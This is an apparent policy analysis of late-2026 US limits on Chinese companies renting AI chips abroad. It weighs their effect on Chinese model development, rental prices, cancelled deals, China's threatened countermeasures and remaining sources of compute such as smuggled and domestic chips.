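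A customer's distance from rented chips hardly affects training, as a ChinaTalk reader pointed out. ChinaTalk itself doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because of network delay. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a more likely obstacle, but they don't apply to public web pages.

ARI has less evidence for its military argument. The letter cites a Georgetown University study that found nearly three-quarters of the suppliers in the Chinese army's AI contracts were civilian companies without state ownership. The study is good evidence that commercial technology can reach the army, but it doesn't identify a military system trained on rented chips.

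A developer with much less computing power than its rivals can still stay close behind them. The United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, according to IFP figures that ServerNews reports. IFP considers distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers, one of the main reasons. Distillation reduces the computing power a developer needs to catch up, so limits on chips should have more effect if American companies also make distillation harder.

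Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, estimates that strict enforcement would widen the American lead over China in total computing power from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. That scenario combines limits on rentals with a crackdown on smuggling and an end to H200 exports. IFP's forecast allows a rough estimate for rentals alone. If Chinese companies lost all 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents and replaced none, China would have 6 million in late 2027 instead of 8.8 million, and the American lead would grow from sixfold to nearly ninefold.

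Moonshot estimates that if it lost all its foreign computing, the gap between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027, according to Reuters' sources in Yam News's *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the timing of his company's next models. Companies have an incentive to blame delays on outside causes, but these statements fit what else is known about their dependence on foreign chips.

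The delay of GLM-5.5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is weaker evidence, because Z.ai had planned to release it in November, the month the rule appeared, and one of Reuters' sources attributed the delay to increasingly effective defences against distillation. The rule may delay the model further, into 2027. On balance, limits on rentals look likely to cause months of delay for developers that depend on rented compute, but much less likely to stop them from training competitive models.

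### The case against

Opponents of limits can point out that a rented chip is easier to take back than a sold one. On this view, the United States should have left rentals alone and saved the threat of cutting them off for a more dangerous moment. Noah Tan notes that the United States can use this threat only once.

Rentals are easier to stop, but a threat to cut one off has to come before the training run ends to affect that model. The White House complained about Kimi K3 after Moonshot had released it, when cutting off the cluster could only have affected the next model.

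Renting chips to Chinese customers may let the United States watch what they do on them. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, American intelligence agencies can demand information from US cloud companies about foreigners abroad. The agencies have less power over a Japanese or Malaysian neocloud, and most cloud companies say they don't monitor customers' work. In August 2026, BIS was still mapping where Chinese companies rented chips, which suggests that it had not been watching closely. Secret intelligence may have been better, but nobody outside government can count that as a proven benefit of renting.

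American companies also make money from rentals. Oracle would earn about $3 billion a year from renting 100,000 chips to Tencent at the price in Datasection's Sydney contract. Nvidia makes its money when it sells the chips, regardless of who rents them. Buying a million H100-equivalents as B300s would cost about $28 billion at the price Datasection paid for its servers, though Nvidia would receive only part of that. Nvidia loses little from limits on rentals while other customers are waiting for chips, because it can sell to them instead, but it would lose more in a glut.

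Bans can't push many more Chinese customers towards Chinese chips for now, because Chinese chip makers already fall short of demand. China Money Network puts their supply at 3.5 million chips in 2026, against demand for more than 5 million. IFP similarly concluded, in an analysis of direct exports, that American chips would add to China's computing power without replacing domestic production.

The claim is more plausible over several years, because a company that fears losing its rented chips has more reason to adapt its software to Huawei's chips. Lau expects all Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips eventually. The day after BIS announced the rule, Huxiu published an essay, *中国不能把自己的AI产业建成英伟达的海外客户* (2026), arguing that China must not let its AI industry become Nvidia's overseas customer.

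But China was already pursuing that policy when rentals were legal. Jordamøn (2026) describes how Beijing blocked imports of chips that Washington had spent years deciding whether to sell. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* finds that permission to buy H200s did not appear to weaken China's push for its own technology. Limits on rentals may speed up that push, but China would have continued it without them.

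Nvidia has argued that broad access to American computing keeps foreign developers tied to American technology. This is partly true, since many Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips because they built their systems around CUDA, its programming software. But using those chips also helped them build strong competitors to American models.

Nvidia responded to the Tencent reports by saying that export rules were designed to allow clouds outside controlled countries. This fairly described what the rules permitted, but it is doubtful that this was their purpose, because BIS had asked the public in 2023 how it should deal with customers who rent computing for powerful models. Even if the government had meant to allow such rentals, making them lawful would not show that they were good policy.

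Several people consulted in China for Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* raised a different objection, that developers short of computing power have less to spare for safety tests. This could be true of developers that want to run such tests. But the same report found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, so they might not spend extra chips on it.

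### Prices and cancelled deals since November

The price of renting a B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October 2026 to $7.19 on 24 November, according to the Liquid Compute index that Stan reports. The price a year earlier was $4.55, so the fall reversed only about a sixth of the year's rise.

The Asia-Pacific neoclouds looking for American customers are also looking for customers in western Europe, according to Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute. He didn't name any sellers or buyers. His company is building an exchange for computing capacity, so he has good contacts in the market and a commercial interest in more trading.

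The price fall is consistent with the rule having an effect, but doesn't show how large that effect was. BIS announced the rule on 16 November, and the two published prices don't show how much of the fall came before then. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the same month, and Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Newly installed chips elsewhere could also have lowered rents. An average can also change simply because different data centres reported prices that week.

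The rule could lower prices by reducing the number of Chinese tenants, which leaves more chips for everyone else, but it could also raise prices later because blocked deliveries mean fewer new chips. Both effects could be large even if the average price changes little, because they would partly cancel out.

A better test would compare how rents for the same chip and contract length changed in Johor and Texas after the announcement. If rents fell by 15 percent in Johor and 3 percent in Texas, the 12-point difference would be a first estimate of the announcement's effect. It would probably be too low, because Asian operators looking for American customers also push down rents in Texas.

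New chips remain scarce. Stan cites a Taiwanese report that new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks and GB300 orders 14 to 26. A company that ordered B300s on 25 November would get them between late May and early September 2027. Machines in Asia can still be empty during this shortage, since a cluster in Johor may have lost its Chinese tenant while manufacturers are still filling other customers' orders. But the surplus may not last, because a company that needs chips in January can't wait until summer and might rent the idle ones instead.

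Cancelled deals are better evidence of the rule's effect than the index. Yam News reports that Moonshot called off a $150 million agreement to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At the price in Datasection's Sydney contract, $150 million would have rented about 1,700 B300s for three years, far above the threshold. The day after the rule took effect, the Emirati company DAMAC, which had reportedly supplied Nvidia computing to Alibaba, withdrew from a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia. Either company could have had other reasons, but the timing suggests that the rule played a part.

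Prices inside China suggest how much Chinese buyers would pay for the same chips. An eight-chip B300 server costs up to $3.4 million on Shenzhen's grey market, more than six times what Datasection paid. In the earlier break-even example, a neocloud that paid $3.4 million would have to charge about $15 an hour, twice the late-November rent abroad. Without an October price, nobody can tell how much the rule raised prices.

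### China's response

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Beijing also called the rule "economic coercion". No specific countermeasure was known by early December.

The threat is credible because China has retaliated before. When the United States extended its blacklist to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Noah Tan puts China's share of world magnet production at 93 percent. The two governments later suspended both measures, so the harm from limiting rentals may depend as much on trade negotiations as on chips.

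Alibaba warned on 19 November that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad, though it was still assessing the effect, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). It had just reported a 53 percent rise in quarterly revenue from AI cloud and computing services, to nearly 61 billion yuan ($9 billion), so the rule threatens its growth abroad more than its survival.

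Moonshot has rented more computing in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips. Renting in Europe offers limited escape from the rule, because its threshold applies there too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that the company has also begun distilling models from Google and Meta as OpenAI and Anthropic block its access. Distillation saves some computing but can't replace a training cluster.

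### The computing power that remains

China makes too few AI chips to replace rented ones. IFP estimated that China would make only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. It expected no Huawei chip to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. Huawei has since moved the release of its Ascend 960DT, a training chip, forward by three quarters to early 2027. If Huawei delivers on time, it may match the H200 sooner than IFP expected, but a shortage of high-bandwidth memory still limits how many such chips it can make.

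The Huxiu essay recommends first moving model serving and smaller adaptation jobs, which are less demanding than large training runs, to Chinese chips. That would make little difference to companies that already train abroad and serve at home, because the work they still have to move is training, the hardest part.

Permitted imports could supply much more if both governments wanted them to. According to King, US licences reportedly allow each customer up to 75,000 H200s, which is about 99 times the rental threshold. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But Nvidia said in November that it was no longer shipping the H200, and Beijing had already been discouraging purchases.

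Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's less powerful workstation chips. They have reportedly ordered more than two million of the upcoming RTX Pro 5500, for delivery after 2026. These chips suit simpler work, such as running smaller models. Chinese regulators are questioning whether companies need them.

Rentals below the threshold will help start-ups more than Moonshot or Tencent. Replacing a million H100-equivalents this way would take at least 1,300 unconnected data centres, each rented up to the limit, while Malaysia has approved 117. A Chinese company could instead try to rent in the United States, where the rule does not appear to apply. In a Rhodium Group scenario where the US government deliberately sends Chinese customers to American hyperscalers, the American lead would shrink from 7 times in 2027 to between 3 and 5 times by 2030, depending on how many chips China makes itself.

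Chinese models can also spread on American chips that no Chinese company is renting. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so a Japanese or American company can download Kimi K3 and serve it to its own customers. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services gives those models a way to reach users. The remote access rule limits what Moonshot can rent but doesn't restrict what others do with a model it has already released.

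Smuggled chips are harder to count and harder to replace when they fail. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that they total between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a middle estimate of 660,000. The United States plans to increase the number of its export control officers abroad from 8 in 2025 to 20 by the end of 2026, and to 65 a year later if Congress funds them. Stricter limits on rentals make this enforcement more important because they raise the value of smuggled servers.

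Some of the chips already being rented remain available, because existing services have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. A developer that finishes a training run before then keeps the model, even if it permanently loses access to the chips.
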